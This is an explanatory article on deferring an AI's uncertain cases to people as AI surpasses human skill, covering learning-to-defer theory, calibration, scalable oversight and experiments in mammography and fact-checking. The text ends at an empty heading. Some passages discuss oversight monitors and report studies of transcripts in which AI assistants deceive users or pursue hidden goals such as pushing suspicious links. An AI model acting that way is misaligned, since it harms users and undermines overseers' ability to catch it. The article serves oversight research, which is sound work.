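# Uncertainty-based deferral to people once AI exceeds human competence

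## What deferral is, and what it assumes about the person who receives the case

Deferral is the practice of handing a case from an AI system to someone or something else because the system is unsure of its answer. The system attaches a confidence to each answer, and its designers choose a threshold. A case is flagged if the confidence falls below that threshold. The receiver is whoever or whatever gets the flagged cases, and in most working systems it is a person. Online platforms moderate content in roughly this way. Software filters out the posts that are easily recognised as inappropriate, and a team of human moderators screens the rest. Deferral is appealing because people spend their time where the software is weakest. But it improves the result only if people answer the flagged cases better than the system would have, and that is a safe assumption for fewer tasks as AI systems improve.

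Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands built an AI model for breast screening that estimates the probability of malignancy in each mammogram and how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, the probability alone determines whether the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. When it is high, two radiologists read the scan, as they do for every scan in the ordinary Dutch programme. The team set the thresholds on half of about 41,000 past examinations and tested them on the other half. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the AI could decide 38% of the examinations by itself. The scheme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every scan, and the recall rate barely changed.

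The division of labour worked because the radiologists did better than the AI on the scans they received. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that, at the same rate of false alarms, the AI found a smaller share of the cancers than the radiologists did on the uncertain scans, while the two were comparable on the certain ones. Suppose a later model outperforms the radiologists even on the scans it is uncertain about, because those scans are harder for them than for the model. Its uncertainty estimates could be as good as before and the clinic could follow the same procedure, but the handovers would now make the readings worse on average.

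### From withholding an answer to choosing who answers

The oldest theory of such systems does not include the person who receives the case. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, now called the reject option. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and a refusal some fixed penalty c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c. If the penalty for a refusal is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident.

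The number c represents the cost of everything that happens after the machine refuses a case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that the framework assumes this cost is constant. The assumption does little harm when the machine reads handwritten digits, since a clerk can read nearly any digit it rejects. It is much less safe when the rejected cases are hard for everybody.

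Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, put the receiver back in and named the result learning to defer. Their system has two stages. A model either answers or passes the case on, and if it passes, an outside decision-maker answers, perhaps with information that the model lacks. Write s = 1 for a case the model passes on and s = 0 for a case it keeps. The loss that the designers try to make small is then the sum, over all cases, of

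(1 − s) × (loss from the model's answer) + s × (loss from the person's answer).

The objective is now the accuracy of the model and the person together, rather than of the model alone, and s serves as a guess about which of them will do better on a given case. Madras and colleagues also proved that if the person's loss is the same on every case, the second term becomes a fixed penalty for deferring, and the objective becomes that of the older scheme, the reject option. A designer who defers on the AI's uncertainty alone is therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that the person who receives the cases is equally good at all of them.

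Madras and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting melanoma. The model is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on its confidence would pass every suspected one to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, it is better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should pass cases on more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. They add that the same reasoning covers bias. If a decision-maker treats one group unfairly, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

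Mozannar and Sontag gave the rule its simplest form. When every error costs the same, the best policy is to defer a case x exactly when

(probability that the AI's best answer to x is right) ≤ (probability that the person's answer to x is right).

An AI should defer a case when the doctor is more likely to be right than it is. High uncertainty lowers the AI's confidence in its own answer but doesn't change the doctor's accuracy. An AI that is 55% confident should therefore keep a case that the doctor would get right half the time, and one that is 90% confident should hand over a case that the doctor would get right 97% of the time. If asking the doctor carries a penalty, the designer subtracts it from the doctor's chance of being right, and the AI defers fewer cases.

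The AI's confidence is sometimes enough by itself to decide which cases to defer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies when this is true for a small model that passes cases to a larger one. The analysis also applies to human receivers because its mathematics is a special case of Mozannar and Sontag's. Confidence alone gives the best routing when it ranks cases in the same order as the first model's advantage over the second. This holds if the receiver is strong on all kinds of input. It can fail if the receiver is a specialist, good on some kinds of input and poor on others, because the first model will then forward cases that the receiver handles worse than it would.

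The right-hand side of the comparison is harder to estimate than the left. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, trained separate predictors for the algorithm's error and the doctors' error on each case, then ranked the cases by the difference. Mozannar and Sontag trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, treating "defer" as one more possible label, so that a model of limited capacity can concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. Both approaches need a record of how people answered. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, objects that learning to defer requires every person who might receive a case to have answered every training case, and that few workplaces have such data because one employee normally handles each decision. Joint training has another drawback: a model that has specialised in the other cases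 cannot advise on the deferred ones, or take them over when staff are missing. Later work has relaxed the assumption of a single, unchanging expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose accuracy changes, and the research it builds on includes methods for several experts and for tired ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

All of these rules use the AI's confidence, which can be good or bad in two separate ways. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

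Three hypothetical systems answer the same 100 questions and get the same 60 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this possibility with the same figure. System B gives 50 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 30%, and 15 of them are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but flagging its low-confidence answers catches 35 of the 40 errors. System C gives 99% where B gives 90%, and 80% where B gives 30%. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 85% flags the same 50 answers as for B.

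The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting half. System A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and systems B and C both score about 0.81. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them changes calibration but not AUROC. An engineer can therefore turn system C into system B by rescaling, but can't do the same with system A. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that better calibration need not identify more errors.

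Deferral needs both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination lets a designer use the AI's confidence to choose which cases to send to a person. The designer also needs calibration to compare the AI's chance of being right with the person's. On the 50 cases where system C has 80% confidence, it is right only 30% of the time. A doctor who is right 60% of the time would seem worse than the AI on those cases, but would get twice as many right.

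Weak discrimination also means that the receiver has to be more accurate. Of the 50 answers that system B flags, 15 were already right, so a person has to get more than 15 of them right before the handover gains anything. If the flagged cases were all errors, a person who got even one right would improve the result. Real systems discriminate much less well than that. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model that errs on 25% of questions, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the errors to 5% by withholding answers also withholds 52% of the right answers. A system that defers instead of withholding sends those right answers to a person, who may replace some of them with wrong ones.

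AI agents work through a task in many steps, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated confidence at each step does not produce calibrated confidence in the whole run.

### Three meanings of "exceeds human competence"

People who say that an AI system exceeds human competence usually mean that it makes fewer errors than people on average across all cases. People may still do better on some groups of cases. A stronger claim is that the AI does better than people even on flagged cases, where it is least certain. The strongest claim is that it does better than people on every recognisable kind of case.

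An invented example shows how much the difference matters. An AI reads 1,000 scans. It is confident about 800 and gets 760 of them right, where people would get 640. It flags the other 200, of which 150 are blurred and 50 show old surgical scars. Its answers are right on 90 of the blurred scans and 30 of the scans with scars. Without deferral, the AI gets 880 scans right in total. Each row of the table is for a different assumed level of human skill on the flagged scans.

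| The AI is better... | People right on the 150 blurred scans | People right on the 50 scarred scans | Total right, AI alone | Total right, all flagged scans go to people | Total right, best division by kind of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on average only | 105 | 35 | 880 | 900 | 900 (people take both kinds) |
| on flagged cases | 60 | 40 | 880 | 860 | 890 (people take the scarred scans) |
| on every kind of case | 75 | 25 | 880 | 860 | 880 (people take none) |

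When the AI is better only on average, people read 780 scans correctly and the AI reads 880, yet deferral adds 20 correct readings. Being better on average is therefore no argument against deferral. Raghu and colleagues found this pattern in real data on diabetic eye disease, where an algorithm made fewer errors than doctors and a mixture of the two made fewer still.

Once the AI is better on flagged cases, the same procedure loses 20 readings. People can still help because they are good at scarred scans, but a threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't take that into account. Someone has to measure how well people do on each kind of scan and route scans accordingly, which is what learning to defer was designed for. People may also have an advantage on some of the 800 scans the AI is confident about, but a confidence threshold never sends those to a person.

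When the AI is better than people on every kind of case, assigning some kinds to people does not improve on using the AI alone. People would still be right on some individual scans that the AI gets wrong, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

A deferred case may go to one person or several, and they may spend more or less time on it. The Dutch scheme sends its doubtful scans to two radiologists, and Raghu and colleagues model human error as a function of the effort spent on a case, which can mean more time or more doctors. Automating the easy cases frees effort for the hard ones. Even if an AI is better on flagged cases than one hurried reader, it may not be better than a panel.

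### Scalable oversight

The question matters most to researchers who want people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They call the problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most skills relevant to the task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives the example of a person trying to judge how good a move is by AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go. The plan aims for a verdict as good as the one the person would reach after understanding all the AI's reasons and reflecting without limit.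 The main proposal is to have AI systems help, for instance by pointing out flaws in each other's work.

Uncertainty matters for deferral because human attention is scarce. AI outputs grow longer and more complex with each generation of models, and Shi and colleagues warn that reviewers working under time pressure make errors that training then builds into the system. In DeepMind's plan, therefore, a monitor that is cheap to run checks everything and escalates the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable and expensive monitors, using uncertainty to help decide when to escalate.

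This saves attention whoever receives the cases. But Jain and colleagues note that sending cases to people can raise accuracy above the AI's own only if people are better than the AI on those cases. Scalable oversight is for work on which AI may outperform people, so its designers cannot assume that a person working unaided will be better.

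## Theory: how much deferral can gain as the AI improves

Handing flagged cases to people changes nothing on the cases the AI keeps, so the effect on accuracy depends only on the flagged ones. People add the answers they get right there, and the system loses the answers the AI would have got right. The gain is

share of cases flagged × (human accuracy on flagged cases − AI accuracy on flagged cases) − cost,

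where the cost covers people's time and any delay, in the same units as accuracy. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, give a more general version. It allows separate penalties for the AI's errors and the person's, a cap on the share of cases that people receive, and information that only the person can see.

Suppose each of three successive generations of an AI reads 1,000 cases and sends people the 100 it is least sure of. The figures are invented.

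| Generation | AI right on its 100 flagged cases | People right on the same 100 | Right answers gained or lost by the handover | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 70 | +15 | +1.5 points |
| Second | 70 | 60 | −10 | −1.0 point |
| Third | 85 | 40 | −45 | −4.5 points |

If we count people's time as five lost right answers per 100 cases, the first generation's gain shrinks to 10 and the second and third generations' losses grow to 15 and 50. A stronger model may also flag fewer cases, which limits the loss. If the third generation flagged only 20 cases and the accuracies stayed the same, handing them over would lose 9 right answers, before counting people's time.

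### Why people do worse on the cases a stronger model flags

The people in this example are as skilled in the third generation as in the first, but their accuracy falls because they receive different cases. A weak model is unsure of many cases that a trained person finds easy, and these raise human accuracy. A stronger model answers most of those easy cases confidently, so the cases it still flags are mostly ones that everybody finds hard.

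This happens only if people and AI find the same cases hard, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and language models on 160 puzzles about the most likely explanation for something. People were right on 82.5% of the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 solved and on 47.8% of those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. On puzzles that at least three quarters of the models failed, people scored 48.7%.

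*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, suggests the opposite. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do better on the kinds people found harder (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, so the questions are not a fair sample of ordinary work. But the results show that human accuracy need not fall as models improve. A designer has to measure it on each new model's flagged cases, because figures from the previous model cover a different set of cases.

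### Opportunity and risk

Two averages cannot show how often a person could correct the AI. For that, Shi and colleagues define two quantities. Opportunity is the share of cases that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and risk is the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. On all remaining cases both are right or both are wrong, so

AI accuracy = share both get right + risk

human accuracy = share both get right + opportunity.

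Subtracting one from the other gives

AI accuracy − human accuracy = risk − opportunity.

A perfect selector picks the right answer whenever either the AI or the person has it. Its accuracy is the share of cases both get right plus opportunity plus risk. The better of the two alone gets the shared part plus the larger of opportunity and risk, so the selector's gain over it is the smaller one, min(opportunity, risk). Opportunity cannot exceed the AI's error rate, because it consists entirely of AI errors. If an AI is right 98% of the time, people can add at most two percentage points, however skilled they are.

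The next table splits up the flagged cases from the earlier example, assuming that people and AI share slightly more errors than chance would produce.

| Generation | Both right | Only people right (opportunity) | Only AI right (risk) | Both wrong | Perfect selector's gain over the better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Third | 36 | 4 | 49 | 11 | 4 |

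People could still correct 15 of the second generation's errors, even though handing over all its flagged cases loses a net 10 right answers. To benefit, the designer needs a rule that selects more cases where only people are right than cases where only the AI is right. The second generation has 15 cases of the first kind and 25 of the second, so the rule must be at least 1.7 times as likely to select a given case of the first kind as one of the second. The third generation has 4 and 49, so the rule must be more than 12 times as likely. As the AI improves, deferral can therefore gain less, and any gain requires a better rule. Existing rules fall far short of perfect selection. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the tested rule added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy, while a perfect one would have added 8.9.

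Shared errors reduce both opportunity and risk. If the second generation's errors were independent of people's, people would be right on 60% of the AI's 30 errors, so opportunity would be 18 cases. The table shows 15 because people and the AI are both wrong on three more cases than they would be by chance. Risk is three cases lower for the same reason.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) consider a selector that sees only the person's answer, the AI's answer and the confidence attached to each. They prove, for a standard statistical model of confidence, that no such selector beats the better of the two sources once their errors are too strongly correlated. Both are then likely to be close to guessing on the cases where they disagree, and their confidence gives little indication of which one is right. The paper's simple formula for this limit is exact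 only when both are right about half the time, so it does not give a cutoff for highly accurate AI. The result also does not cover discussion, in which a person and an AI may reach an answer that neither had at the start.

### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. Suppose the flagged cases are scans, and the four that only people get right in the third generation are cancers that the AI would miss. The 49 that only the AI gets right are healthy women whom people would recall unnecessarily. If missing a cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, the handover prevents harm equal to 80 false alarms and causes 49. The handover is then worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy by 45 cases in 100. Likewise, a tiny gain in accuracy can justify an expensive review if the review prevents serious enough errors.

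An expert's opinion can also be useless when one kind of error is worse than the other. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that consulting a person is worth exactly the expected improvement from the actions it changes. Suppose an AI estimates a 30% chance that a patient has a disease. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat patients above 50%, so a radiologist whose reading raises the probability to 60% changes the decision. If missing the disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the threshold drops to one in six. The AI's estimate is already above that, so the same reading wouldn't change the decision.

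Shah and colleagues tested this with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists, each judging five conditions. When missed diseases and false alarms were weighted equally, the readings that added the most information tended to be the most valuable for the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48. The correlation disappeared when missed diseases were weighted five times as heavily as false alarms. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily instead, the estimated value of consulting the radiologist was zero on every case in 18 of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition.

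Which cases to flag also depends on how bad each kind of error is. An AI deciding between two answers is most uncertain at 50%, but with a decision threshold of one in six, the decisions most easily changed are those near 17%. In the test where misses were weighted heavily and people had time to read 10% of cases, sending them the cases nearest the threshold gained about a quarter more than sending the most uncertain ones.

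### When the person sees the AI's answer

So far, the human accuracy in the gain formula has been that of people answering without help. But a person who receives a flagged case can often see what the AI proposed, and the formula should then use the accuracy of advised people. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well advised people perform as the AI improves.

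In this theory, the evidence on a question is a large pool of separate clues. The person and the AI each have some of them, and overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. A better AI gathers more clues from the part of the pool it can reach, such as records and test results. If it gathers them at random, the overlap stays about the same from one generation of AI to the next. The overlap changes if the AI gains access to new kinds of evidence, for instance through a new sensor.

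The person in their model makes one mistake, correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence even when it rests on clues the person has already counted. In one of their medical examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. After one positive verdict, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two positive verdicts based on independent evidence, it is 83.1%. If the AI has only reread the doctor's scan and always reaches the same verdict, the probability is still 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83.1%.

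To compare the options, Amin and colleagues measure information by its precision, which is higher when an estimate based on it varies less around the truth. Let p be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, h that of the person's clues and a that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are

person alone: 1 / (p + h)

AI alone: 1 / (p + a)

advised person: 1 / T + 2 × overlap × a / T², where T = p + h + a.

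The last term is the penalty for overlap, which arises because shared clues add nothing new and the person counts them twice. Amin and colleagues name four possible outcomes. Augmentation means advice makes the person perform better than they would alone, and impairment means it makes them perform worse. Complementarity means the advised person outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Automation means the AI alone performs best.

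The pattern depends on the overlap. The table sets p and h to 1, so the AI matches the unaided person when a is 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Advised person is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | a below 1.55 | a above 1.55 |
| 67% | a below 0.68 | a from 0.68 to 1.10 | a above 1.10 |
| 85% | a below 1 | never | a above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps when the person already has fewer than half of its clues. When the person already has 67% of them, a weak AI does harm because it repeats more than it adds, and advice is the best arrangement only within a narrow range of AI ability. At 85%, advice is never the best arrangement, and the AI should take over as soon as it is better than the person.

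Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI improves and people's use of it does not, the AI alone will eventually do better than a person using it, because people double-count the clues that both they and the AI have. A person who discounted those shared clues correctly would have all the AI's information plus their own, so the AI alone would never do better.

The formulas also limit this conclusion. Comparing the errors of the AI alone and the advised person, and simplifying, shows that the AI alone is better only when

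share of the person's information that the AI also has > ½ × (1 + h / (p + a)).

The right-hand side is always more than one half. So if the AI can reach at most half of what the person knows, it never overtakes the person it advises, however good it becomes and even if the double counting continues. In this model, automation is inevitable only for work where the AI can reach most of what people know.

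### Whether people's use of AI improves

The conclusion also assumes that people do not get better at using AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people learn how far to trust an assistant. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

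People who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned which chatbots to trust. A chatbot with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a bad record 21%. Without the correct answers, people didn't learn this, and the rates were 38% for the good record and 48% for the bad one. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

Instruction may not make up for missing feedback. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), a lesson in AI literacy had no significant effect on how well people ranked items for survival with an assistant's help. The assistant's advice was also worse when it repeated more of the user's mistakes. When the assistant repeats a user's error, the user may mistake it for a second opinion, which could add a form of overlap that the pool of clues leaves out. Practice has had varied results. *Open Questions Towards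 Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research in which some chess players who used AI feedback improved and others stagnated, depending on how they engaged with it.

None of these experiments tested correlation neglect. It is easier to learn that an assistant is often wrong than to work out which parts of its advice repeat what one already knows. Still, the results suggest that people can get better at using AI when they learn the correct answer soon after deciding. Flagged cases often don't provide this feedback, especially when nobody can easily tell whether the AI was right, so the assumption that people don't improve is more plausible for those cases.

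### Asking for a fact instead of an answer

If people's remaining advantage is information, they may contribute more by giving it to the AI than by answering themselves. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) makes the point that people can beat a predictor that uses its inputs ideally only if they know something those inputs leave out. As an AI approaches that ideal, the case for involving a person depends more on what the person can see or find out that the AI can't.

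*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how much information deferral can waste. A patient has one of four conditions, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The machine sees only the first fact, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and the doctor knows only the second, from talking to the patient.

| | Second fact: no | Second fact: yes |
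|---|---|---|
| First fact: no | condition 1 | condition 2 |
| First fact: yes | condition 3 | condition 4 |

Each fact rules out two conditions, so the machine and the doctor must each guess between the remaining two and are right half the time. Deferral replaces one guess with another, so accuracy stays at 50% whichever cases the machine hands over. If their guesses are independent, opportunity and risk are 25% each, so even a perfect selector would reach only 75%. But the machine gets every case right if the doctor tells it the second fact.

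Pugnana and colleagues' method, learning to ask, uses one model that takes only the ordinary inputs and another that also takes the expert's input. When experts have time for only a fixed share of cases, the best policy is to ask about those where their input is expected to reduce the error most. As with deferral, the AI's uncertainty alone is not enough to identify these cases.

Their test on about 4,400 chest X-rays gives the idea limited support. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, asking did no better than deferring. When it gave a probability for each of four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about five points over deferral. But the system beat both the expert and the machine only when it asked about at least 95% of the images. The probabilities came from the share of several physicians who had reported each condition, so part of the gain may have come from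 consulting several doctors rather than one.

Asking people for facts can remain useful after the AI has become better than they are at answering the question. A nurse may diagnose patients less accurately than an AI does and still be the only one who knows that a patient stopped taking a medicine last week. This advantage lasts until the AI can get the fact some other way.

### Choosing among all possible receivers

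A person is only one possible receiver. Shah and colleagues note that their calculation also puts a value on a further diagnostic test or a more expensive measurement. The general rule is to choose, for each case, the option with the highest

expected value of the outcome − cost of using that option.

The options include acting on the AI's answer, asking a person, checking the answer, using more compute and taking no action. Using more compute may mean letting a model reason for longer, or sampling several answers and keeping the most common one.

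Suppose an AI recommends a treatment and is 85% likely to be right. The right treatment is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −10, and leaving the patient untreated for now is worth 0. A person would choose correctly 40% of the time. More compute would raise the AI's chance of being right to 92%. A laboratory check would pass every right recommendation and one in ten wrong ones, and the clinic would withhold treatment if the recommendation failed the check.

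| Option | Expected value before cost | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the AI's answer | 0.85 − 1.50 = −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Ask a person to decide | 0.40 − 6.00 = −5.60 | 0.05 | −5.65 |
| Spend more compute, then act | 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Check, and act only if it passes | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Take no action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check is the clinic's best option here, followed by more compute and then waiting. Deferring to the person is the worst option, although that person might be worth asking for a missing fact.

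The same rule applies when the receiver is a machine. *System Switch* (2026) tests a fast model that chooses commands in a game and passes its least confident decisions to a slower model that reasons first. Handing over 30% of decisions raised accuracy from 56% to 75%, while the slower model alone scored 69%. The uncertainty around the 75% is wide, so the evidence that the pair beats both models is weak. There is stronger evidence that the pair matches the slower model while using it for only a fraction of decisions. A different fast model, which training had made better than the slower one, never gained from handing over decisions.

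Taking no action can be the best option even when nobody can answer. In the example, acting is worth more than waiting only if the chance of being right exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. An AI with an 85% chance of being right should therefore wait, even though it is more likely to be right than anyone else. Uncertainty may thus give a system good reason to stop but no reason to let a person choose the answer. The off-switch game, a formal model of when a machine should let a person shut it down, deals with a related problem.

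Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies systems that act when their confidence is above a threshold and otherwise fall back on a safe default, such as showing the most popular films instead of personal recommendations. Raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining actions, provided that no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. This condition nearly held when the system was unsure because it had little data, but it failed on film ratings when tastes changed over time. Doku measured confidence there by the number of past ratings, so many old ratings produced high confidence in outdated predictions, and withholding actions on that basis was as erratic as withholding them at random.

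Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on what happens in the meantime. If the patient deteriorates without treatment and that harm counts as 2, the last row of the table becomes −2, and acting on an answer that is 85% likely to be right is better than waiting.

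## Experiments that send the AI's uncertain cases to people

Most experiments that combine people with AI show people the AI's answer to every case and leave the decision to them, which does not test deferral. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance.

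The experiments used different tasks and scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted 370 comparisons to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. On average, people with AI advice scored higher than people alone (g = +0.64) but lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23). If the standard deviation were 10 points, these differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

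Combining people with AI worked better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly by themselves and 90% when they saw the AI's predictions. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time by themselves and 69% with predictions, less than the 73% they would have achieved by accepting every prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

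Deferral might still work despite these losses. A person who decides every case can overrule the AI where it is confident and right, but a person who receives only the cases it flags as uncertain can't, and may still do better than the AI on those. Three later studies tested this with language models.

### Checking facts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

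The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to break a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations as evidence and judge each claim. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. They also recruited 475 people online, without selecting for skill at fact-checking, and collected about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

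The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among them on 80.6%. The researchers then flagged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, not much better than guessing between two options, and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on the flagged sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, a significant improvement on the AI alone.

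The gain formula reproduces this result. The flagged sentences were 14.6% of the total, so the gain was

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points,

which takes 87.7% to 89.3%.

The same figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, and that people would have been right on about 82% of them. The AI's accuracy is therefore 32 points lower on the flagged sentences than on the kept ones, while people's is only 11 points lower. Deferral needs low confidence to pick out cases that are much harder for the AI but only a little harder for people.

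Each extra right answer took about two hours of human work. People made roughly 1,500 ratings, at about 25 an hour, to gain about 30 right answers. The reported gain may also be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. But a range of thresholds below 74% improved on the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on one particular threshold.

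### Nine datasets

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* extended the test to 1,886 questions from nine datasets covering science, logic puzzles, long texts, facts that people can look up, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, each question 20 times, and collected at least three answers per question from a pool of 420 people recruited online. They dropped one dataset because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set thresholds and tested those thresholds on the other 952.

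The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for combining them reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. A conventional significance test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could hardly distinguish this gain from no gain.

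Deferral gained so little because people were less accurate than the AI on the flagged questions. The researchers flagged the 10% of questions in each dataset on which the AI was least confident, or 20% for the puzzles, and 122 of these were in the test set. The AI was right on 37.7% of the 122, individual people on 28.4%, and a majority vote of three people on 35.2%, so handing over all of them would have lowered accuracy even with the vote. Always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and people's would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, because people got some questions right that the AI got wrong.

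*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also gives results for each dataset. In the table, the last row combines the three datasets on deception.

| Kind of question | Number flagged | AI right, all test questions | AI right, flagged questions | Majority of people right, flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 20 | 87% | 30% | 45% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 68% | 33% | 50% |
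| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 62% | 26% | 28% |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Long texts (QuALITY) | 16 | 81% | 63% | 38% |
| Deceptive AI assistants | 17 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

The numbers are small, and the people's score on the science questions is doubtful because the right answer was always the first option. Still, deferral seems to have failed for two reasons. On the puzzles and the expert questions, the AI's low confidence did pick out its errors, but people could rarely answer those questions either. On the transcripts about deception, the AI was at least as accurate on the ones it was least sure of as on the others, so low confidence was no guide to its errors.

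A larger check on 306 of these transcripts confirmed the second problem. The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring the AI's confidence, and all of them had an AUROC close to 0.5, or chance. On a mixture of questions from all the datasets, the best method scored 0.81. In one of the deception datasets, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while highly confident, which rescaling its confidence can't fix.

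People could still have helped with the deception transcripts. In one dataset, an AI tutor has a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click on a suspicious link. People noticed attempts to extract personal information, such as a researcher's email address, that the AI judging the transcripts missed, while that AI noticed dangerous links that people missed. A confidence threshold cannot use this difference, but a rule based on the content of each case might.

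### Better rules for choosing the receiver

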